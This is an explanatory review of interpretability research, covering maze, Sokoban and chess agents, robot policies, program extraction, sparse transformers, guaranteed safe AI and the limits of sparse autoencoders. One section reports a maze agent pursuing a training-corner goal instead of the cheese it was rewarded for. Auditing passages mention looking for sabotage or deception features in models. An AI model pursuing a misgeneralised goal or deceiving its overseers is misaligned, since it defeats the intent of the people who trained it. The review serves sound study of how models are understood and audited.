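Because each channel has a plain meaning, the weights between channels have one too. Some weights extend a route by one square. Walls add negative values, which the same weights spread back along the route until a different route becomes stronger. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. To test this, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the planned route then went through the wall. They found the main parts of this mechanism in four more networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The 2024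 study had found no sign, with low confidence, that the agent compares alternative plans, but the weights provide some evidence that it does.

This account predicted a flaw that does not show in ordinary play. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first, but no channel represents a route's length. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. The training reward penalised every step, but the agent had learned a rule that only tends to save steps.

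It also led to a repair of the agent, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the output stage, which accepts only one board size, and the recurrent layers could then handle larger boards. The layers still failed on long zigzag levels above 15 by 15. The 2025 study found that the stored route fades as it gets longer. In an invented example, a signal that keeps 80 per cent of its strength at each square falls to about 1 per cent after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each square to 96 per cent, leaving about 44 per cent after 20 squares.

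When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the state by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of another level, which it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. A larger factor could make the network fail. In my example, a factor of 1.4 would make the signal grow at every square, and in the real network that factor left one plan stuck in a loop, with chaotic activations elsewhere.

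 Training on larger boards might fix the problem too, and an engineer with computing power to spare would probably try that first.

### An agent that pursued the wrong goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent with a known fault. During training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

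A simple statistical model could predict some of this behaviour without examining the agent's network. Using three distances measured in each maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, it was 82.4 per cent accurate at predicting whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was 71.4 per cent accurate.

The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that were active at the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose a goal. The move changed in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value could send the agent towards the matching part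 of the maze.

Editing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. It sometimes ignored the false cheese, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The edits change the cheese's apparent location, but they don't make the agent prefer cheese to the corner. The obvious way to fix that preference is to vary the cheese's position in training, which requires no knowledge of the channels.

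### A chess network that finds the right move and rejects it

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so the patching method needed little modification. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's, then patched in activations from the changed position one square at a time.

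Experiments on Leela's chess network show that it looks ahead in at least some positions. When the network chose a move, the square where the same player would move a piece after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Patching that square in layer 10 typically reduced the odds of the right move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. A probe could also predict the player's later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

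Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often doesn't play the move its look-ahead finds. They adapted the logit lens to Leela, which rescales its activations differently from most language models, and read off the top-ranked move after every layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these positions, they found that the look-ahead still worked.

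Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. To measure such preferences, the researchers used scores for king safety, threats and similar concepts from an older chess program. If a layer gives move $m$ the probability $\pi(m)$, and the move changes a concept's score by $\Delta c_m$, the layer's preference for the concept is

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

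For example, if a layer gives 60 per cent to a move that lowers king safety by 30 points and 40 per cent to one that raises it by 20, its preference is −18 + 8 = −10. Late layers put more weight on safety than early ones do. Steering layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions in a separate set of puzzles.

On 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had solved before. Some of the new solutions had not appeared at any layer without steering, so the steering did more than uncover hidden answers. Puzzles also favour sacrifices, so better results on them don't show that the network would play better games. Leela's ordinary search recovers many of the lost solutions without steering, though it needs more computation. The study is useful for debugging mainly because it rules out a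 broken look-ahead and points to a different cause.

### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used steering to change the behaviour of two such models without further training. They tested OpenVLA in a simulator and π0 on a physical UR5 robot arm. The hardware test matters because a real arm faces conditions that a simulator leaves out. The researchers acknowledge that such methods fall far short of classical robotics, which uses explicit models of motion and control. An engineer who only needs to limit an arm's speed can do that in an ordinary controller.

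Internal tools may be more useful for finding out why a robot ignores an instruction. It may have failed to connect the words with the right object, or it may have connected them but moved wrongly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could read the connection with over 99 per cent success, and concludes that the fault lies later, in the part that produces actions. As in Leela, the right information was present but the output was wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) therefore applies attribution and patching to the action-producing parts of two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to see how they respond to altered instructions.

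For repair, *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) picks out the attention heads that matter for a new task and trains only those. Hase and colleagues found in their work on editing facts that the components that seem responsible for a behaviour aren't always the best ones to change, so this method is worth comparing with training the whole model.

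### Shared mechanisms and failed transfers

The best evidence that different architectures learn similar mechanisms comes from giving them the same task. Mamba and transformers both learn induction circuits, and Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that look for resources while avoiding predators. But similar mechanisms can be in different places in different architectures, as the one-token delay in Mamba shows, so an engineer can reuse the hypothesis and the test but can't assume the location is the same.

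Features are harder to reuse. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out that an autoencoder trained on one robot model has its own list of features, which makes it difficult to compare concepts between models. Averaging activations over tokens, a common shortcut, can also fail. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites a study by Grant and colleagues of five robot models, which mix image, language and body-position tokens. They found that averaging destroyed information needed for action, and that the reconstruction error did not reveal the loss.

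A mechanism found on some inputs may not carry over even to other inputs to the same network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that Leela can take account of future moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. But how much the squares of those moves mattered depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and for two types, patching any single attention head had little effect.

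## Symbolic, hybrid and transparent-by-design systems

In most of the work described so far, the network stays in use after researchers explain it, so if the explanation is incomplete, their knowledge of the running system is too. Engineers can get around this by turning the network into an ordinary program and running that instead. They can also give the network only part of the job, or train it to be easier to interpret.

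### From a network to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and then automatically converts it into Python code. It has four steps:

1. Train. MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every answer in a test batch right.
2. Simplify. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS switches to an equivalent set with a simpler structure. It then rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
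3. Find the distinct states. MIPS records the network's state after each item and looks for clusters or a regular grid.
4. Find formulas. It tabulates which state and output follow from each state and input, then searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

The third step turns continuous activations into discrete values that a program can store. For example, if a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write each value as $1.5k + 0.2$, with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program then only has to store $k$.

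For the addition of two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the output digit $a$ and the carried digit $b$. If $c$ and $d$ are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program repeats

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR, so $a'$ is 1 when an odd number of the three digits are 1. This is how it adds 3 (011) and 1 (001), starting from the right.

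| Position | $c$ | $d$ | Carried in | Output | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 100, or 4. The network had learned the column addition that children learn at school.

Some programs were harder to read. Without the simplification step, the code for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the code just stored the five numbers and added them. Even after simplification, the program that checks whether two bits are both 1 used a formula with six clauses.

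Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model.

| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both | 19 |
| MIPS only | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 |
| Neither | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but the comparison was not fair. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to guess each rule from two lists of ten numbers, whereas MIPS trained its networks on batches of 4,096 examples. The researchers also left out any task that their networks could not learn. They claim only that the two methods complement each other. A current language model might solve many of the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed.

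MIPS failed when the network's states were too noisy or did not form distinct clusters. For example, the networks that found the most common number in a list seem to have used continuous quantities, so there was no finite table to extract. Larger states also make the search much harder, because MIPS labels clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment. There are $4! = 24$ assignments for two bits, $8! = 40{,}320$ for three and about 21 trillion for four.

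### What a proof about the program covers

Michaud and colleagues rewrote the addition program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that it adds correctly. If the program replaces the network, the proof applies to the system in use. The proof doesn't have to account for small unexplained errors in a network, such as those that weakened the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues.

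The published proof covers only ten-digit binary numbers, although the paper's main text and *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the result, describe it as covering any numbers. There are about a million ($2^{20}$) pairs of such numbers, so a computer could have tried them all. People also did the translation and annotation by hand.

The proof needed a definition of correct addition, and Dafny already provided one. An engineer who has a correct program doesn't need to extract another from a network. Extraction is more useful when correct answers are easier to recognise than to compute, or when a network has learned a method that nobody knew.

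*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) later extracted programs automatically from small transformers in the style of GPT-2. The programs are in RASP, a language whose basic operations match those a transformer can perform. Some models that kept working on inputs longer than their training examples turned out to contain simple RASP-like programs. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracted readable programs from a Discrete Transformer, an architecture designed for the purpose. The RASP study used algorithmic and formal-language tasks, which have exact rules, so it is far from showing that a program can be extracted from a chat model.

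According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), other methods such as NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT extract symbolic rules that only approximate how a trained network separates its classes. If the network stays in use, a proof about the rules does not cover the network's behavior on inputs where the two disagree.

### A correct program with a wrong label

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a neural network that turns an image or text into symbols with a program or solver that reasons over them. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects made of rubber or metal. The system wrongly answered "rubber". The symbols passed to the program showed that the error came from the network, which had labelled a green cylinder as rubber in a picture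 where the material was hard to make out.

A simplified version of such a case might look like this.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Material, according to the network | Actual material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Cube | Metal | Metal |
| 2 | Green | Cylinder | Rubber | Metal |

To find what the green cylinder is made of, the program selects the green objects, selects the cylinders among them and returns the material. Each step is correct, but the answer is wrong because the network's labels are wrong. Formal verification could prove that the program gives the right answer for every correctly labelled scene, but it would not find this fault. The whole system can therefore be unreliable even if the program is perfect. If the network labels each object correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all the labels right in only $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent, of scenes with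 ten objects.

Reading the symbols locates the fault without access to activations, and a person can correct the label and run the program again. But the symbols don't explain why the network chose "rubber". *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. A symbolic trace is faithful to the reasoning program, but explaining how the network produced its symbols takes other tools, such as circuits or replacement networks.

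For the cylinder, an engineer could train a probe for material at each layer. If the probe detected metal in the middle layers, the network would have extracted the right information but not used it, much as Leela finds winning moves that it doesn't play. If no layer contained the information, the picture might be ambiguous, or the network might need more examples of dull metal. An engineer who can easily generate such examples would probably add them to the training data before building any probes.

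The same division of labour works for language. The 2026 survey that covers NeSyFOLD also describes Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a solver draws the conclusions. If the solver can't process the translation, the model receives the error message and tries again. On several benchmarks, this did substantially better than asking the model to reason in words. But the solver returns an error only when the logic is malformed. If the model translates "only members may enter" as "every member may enter", the solver will accept the translation and draw valid conclusions from the wrong rule.

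### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes reasoning shortcuts, in which a network learns the wrong symbols but the system still gives correct answers, which makes the error hard to notice. This can happen when training checks only the final decision. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network's "red light" symbol responds to both, the car will stop every time it should, but the reasoning trace will give a false reason whenever there is a pedestrian and no red light.

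The fault becomes dangerous when the rules change. If an engineer reused the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights, the ambulance might mistake a pedestrian for a red light and not stop. This could happen even with a valid proof that the ambulance follows its rules.

The direct way to catch a shortcut is to test whether the network assigns the right symbols, for example to pictures of pedestrians crossing at a green light. This doesn't require looking inside the network, but someone has to suspect that it confuses pedestrians with red lights, or label enough pictures to reveal the confusion. Attribution might raise that suspicion if it showed that features for people contribute strongly to the red-light symbol.

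Some hybrid systems can't be read until someone has worked out what their symbols mean. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a network reads a three-by-three board on which handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank, while another part of the system learns a logical rule about the board. The network's three output units start without labels, so after training the researchers checked which digits each unit responded to and labelled it accordingly. They could then read the rule. One version of the system found a fully correct formula in 4 of 30 training runs.

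A concept bottleneck model fixes the names in advance. It computes a list of concepts $c = g(x)$ from the input, then makes its decision $y = f(c)$ from those concepts alone. For example, a model could grade arthritis from an X-ray by first scoring bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, then calculating

$$y = 0.6 \times \text{spurs} + 0.4 \times \text{narrowing}$$

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the grade is 0.62. A doctor who sees that the "spurs" are a flaw in the image can set the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.08. Training on labelled concepts also makes shortcuts less likely, because it checks the concepts as well as the grade.

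In return, people have to choose and label the concepts, and the model may lose accuracy if the concepts leave out something important. The network $g$ is still opaque, and because the scores are graded rather than yes or no, it can encode information in them that the concept names don't describe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work that extends the idea to generative models and protein design.

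### Transformers with few connections

Developers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find, without naming concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

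The researchers trained the models on Python code. To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other component fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about $e^{-0.15}$, or 86 per cent, for the right token. When the models predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary dense model's. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

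The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit led the researchers to a bug. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far:

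$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Suppose the model writes two closing brackets when the signal is above 0.1. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives a signal of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model leaves out a bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite error, an extra closing bracket.

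The researchers could tell from the circuit which inputs to try and why the model would fail on them, which is the help an engineer would want from a readable model, though a tester who happened to try long lists would also have found the bug. However, Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this detail. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

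*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same circuit patterns in dense ones.

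They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is another replacement network, so it too may not be faithful to the model it is meant to explain.

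### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She warns that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm to society. An explanation can make an opaque model seem acceptable without making it safer, and where the explanation doesn't match the model, it misleads the person relying on it.

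Her argument depends on good interpretable models being available. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. It contrasts these decisions with the low-stakes problems the field developed around, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a few errors do little harm.

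The obvious reply to Rudin is that for some tasks no readable model performs as well. Gao and colleagues were not addressing her argument, but their figures support this reply for language. A company would need at least 100 times as much computing power to match even a small dense model with a readable one, and could not match a frontier model at any realistic price. A concept bottleneck avoids some of that extra computation only where people can list the concepts that matter.

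These figures don't undermine Rudin's argument about the decisions she had in mind. A model that predicts a patient's risk from twenty measurements doesn't need a chatbot's abilities, so the performance of chatbots is no reason to make it opaque. The dispute is over whether an equally accurate readable model exists for a given task, which a developer can test by trying to build one. If the attempt fails and the decision still matters, explaining the black box may be better than using it unexplained, though Rudin might say that nobody should use it.

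### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal would leave the AI opaque and check what it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a bound, such as

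$$\Pr\left(\text{the output violates the specification} \mid \text{world model}\right) \le p$$

One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The specification would rule out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the world model would relate molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the AI would have to verify that the risk of harmful use stayed below a conservative limit.

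Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can get a safety guarantee from an AI they don't understand by requiring it to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People would then have to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model.

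Engineers could still use interpretability to turn a network into code that they can verify, as MIPS does. Interpretability could also help them check a specification that forbids a chatbot from giving advice it believes to be harmful, which would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. And a verifier could use a network's internal states to guide its search for dangerous inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider extracting a readable version of the AI's whole decision procedure and proving its safety directly, without a separate world model. They suspect this would often be harder. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. They regard the choice between the two approaches as an empirical question whose answer may vary by field.

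### Whether anyone can verify the world model

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates this with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. According to the essay, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

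The essay argues that the most worrying threats are far harder to model than a landing. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do might require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need data about starting conditions, and scientists had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Disinformation is hard even to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

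A commenter replies that the essay attacks a stronger proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their nearer-term examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anyone's body. That seems feasible for a list of known pathogens, but it would not stop someone from making a new one.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe with a probability of at least

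$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 1,000 steps, that is 99.9 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand. The calculation is easy if $\varepsilon$ is known, but nobody knows its value for human biology or politics.

Other parts of the system may also need to be interpretable. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce the world model for complex settings, and say people should ideally be able to understand it. Some of their specifications are logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts. Such a network could mislabel harm, as the CLEVR network mislabelled the cylinder, without invalidating the proof.

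The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes similar objections about biology. It supports using AI to write verified software but argues that an approach limited to such tools would not be competitive with generally capable AI.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple, has changed its plans. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says the programme set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a planned award of £18 million to develop the machine learning for this. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said that it had stopped the selection for that award and was expanding another part of the programme, which had focused on controllers for physical systems,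 into a toolkit for mathematical assurance that also covers software and hardware.

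## Barriers to use at scale

Nobody can yet build a readable substitute for a frontier language model or prove much about such a model, so anyone who wants to use the internals has to work with it as it is. Many investigators lack the money and access for this. The resulting explanations are also incomplete, and they can change when someone repeats the work.

### Computing, storage and labour

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows roughly how much computing power and storage it takes to cover a whole model. It is a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open language models. Training them took about 15 per cent as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the researchers stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations.

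Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. If each activation vector has 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, one token needs 8,000 bytes, compared with about four for its text. Storing activations for five billion tokens would take 40 terabytes for one place in the network and 4,000 terabytes for 100 places.

A company that has just trained a model could probably afford an extra 15 per cent, although the proportion may differ for much larger models. It would have to pay again for each new model, except perhaps for lightly fine-tuned versions of an old one. Most of the expense comes from replacement networks. Plain probes cost very little by comparison, as Google's use of them on Gemini shows.

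Each feature in an autoencoder needs a label. At one minute per feature, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label 30 million of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company uses an AI system to identify what the features mean. At that time, researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected in one model, and were still trying to automate the search.

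Automation has therefore made labels affordable, but people still have to check the important ones. Automation also does not guarantee that an agent will use the labels well, as AuditBench showed.

### Why a missing feature goes unnoticed

According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the features found would cover at most about 3 per cent of the concepts. The billion is a guess, since nobody knows how to count the concepts in a model.

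Coverage looks much better when researchers measure how much of a model's activity a replacement network reproduces. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku also had 30 million features, and it left only about a fifth of the MLPs' output unexplained. The low and high estimates of coverage could both be right, because common concepts account for most of the activity. For example, a model might have 1,000 common concepts, each present in one token in 100, and a million rare ones, each present in one token in a million. An average token would then contain ten common concepts and one rare one. A list of only the common concepts would cover 0.1 per cent of the concepts but 91 per cent of their appearances.

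A feature missing from an autoencoder is hard to notice. Training reduces the average error, and a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely affects that average. When the concept does appear, the autoencoder represents it with whatever broader features it has and leaves the rest as error. If the concept is a rare poison, an auditor might see features for chemistry and medicine and have no reason to think the list of features was incomplete.

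*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the study's largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The researchers could find these gaps because they had a complete list of boroughs, but no such list exists for the ways a model might deceive someone.

An auditor can partly compensate by checking the reconstruction error for the answer under investigation. A large error shows that something is missing, but not what. Patching a whole activation vector avoids the problem, because the copied vector includes everything the autoencoder would have left out. Neither method provides the full inventory that enumerative safety would need. Chris Olah, who helped found both the field and Anthropic, has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's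 *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

### Features that change when training is repeated

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about 30 per cent of the features had a match pointing in a similar direction in another run. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent between runs than those that keep only the largest activations.

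An auditor may find no feature for sabotage in a model only because of the random values from which the autoencoder's training started. Training several autoencoders and combining their lists of features would help. If two lists of 131,000 features overlap by 30 per cent, together they contain about 223,000 different features. But training two autoencoders takes twice as much compute as training one, and a third would probably add more features.

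Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to break up activations, but that its features should not be treated as a complete and universal list of what the model uses. A useful breakdown is enough for debugging, because if subtracting a feature fixes a fault without damaging anything else, it matters little that another autoencoder would have divided up the same activity differently. But this variation between autoencoders is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model lacks something, and so is the way features can change when someone rewords a sentence.

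Heap and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the automated scores that researchers use to judge features. A language model writes a label for a feature, and the score measures how well that label predicts which other texts activate the feature. The researchers found similar scores for autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers and on transformers with random weights.

A random network still passes along information about the words it receives. One of its features might be active whenever the word "piano" appears, so "piano" would be an accurate label even though the network can do nothing with the word. A high score for a label shows that the feature follows some pattern in the text, but not that the network learned or uses the pattern. Steering is a better test because a random network produces gibberish regardless of the steering direction.

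These findings help explain why enthusiasm for autoencoders faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment of 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Features that had seemed precise also turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text.

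### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire on 15 October 2026, argues that most individual neurons are readable. If that is right, researchers would not need a second network to interpret them. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view. He wrote *Zoom In* (2020) with Olah and others, which introduced the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and he later started a project at OpenAI that failed to find a meaning for most neurons in a language model.

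The essay returns to the most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

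*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, each neuron covered a broad concept, such as cars in general, while in the large ones it covered a particular kind of car. Under the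 superposition hypothesis, the small versions should instead have packed unrelated concepts together because they were short of neurons.

He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

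For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, called poles, can respond to different things. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The table compares this estimate with earlier ones.

| Audit | Network | Result |
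|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Language model with one layer | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata's OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons had one main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron poles had one main job |

thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. The two results for GPT-2 XL show why. The network had not changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and different standards. Chance plays little part, since a random sample of 500 neurons would usually give the right percentage to within about four points.

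Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on the standard for deciding whether a neuron has one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which may or may not count as the same job. His tool also listed seemingly unrelated jobs for this neuron, but many were places where the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it only looked at earlier text. He says the exact figure isn't very important and that he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

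Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An ingenious person can find a phrase to cover almost any collection of things. The V-shape explanation is less open to this objection because it also predicts what the neuron won't respond to. But Sharkey and colleagues had warned that even arbitrary directions can get plausible labels, so a good control would be to run the same audit on random mixtures of neurons. If most of those also seemed to have one main job, the 90 per cent figure would mean little.

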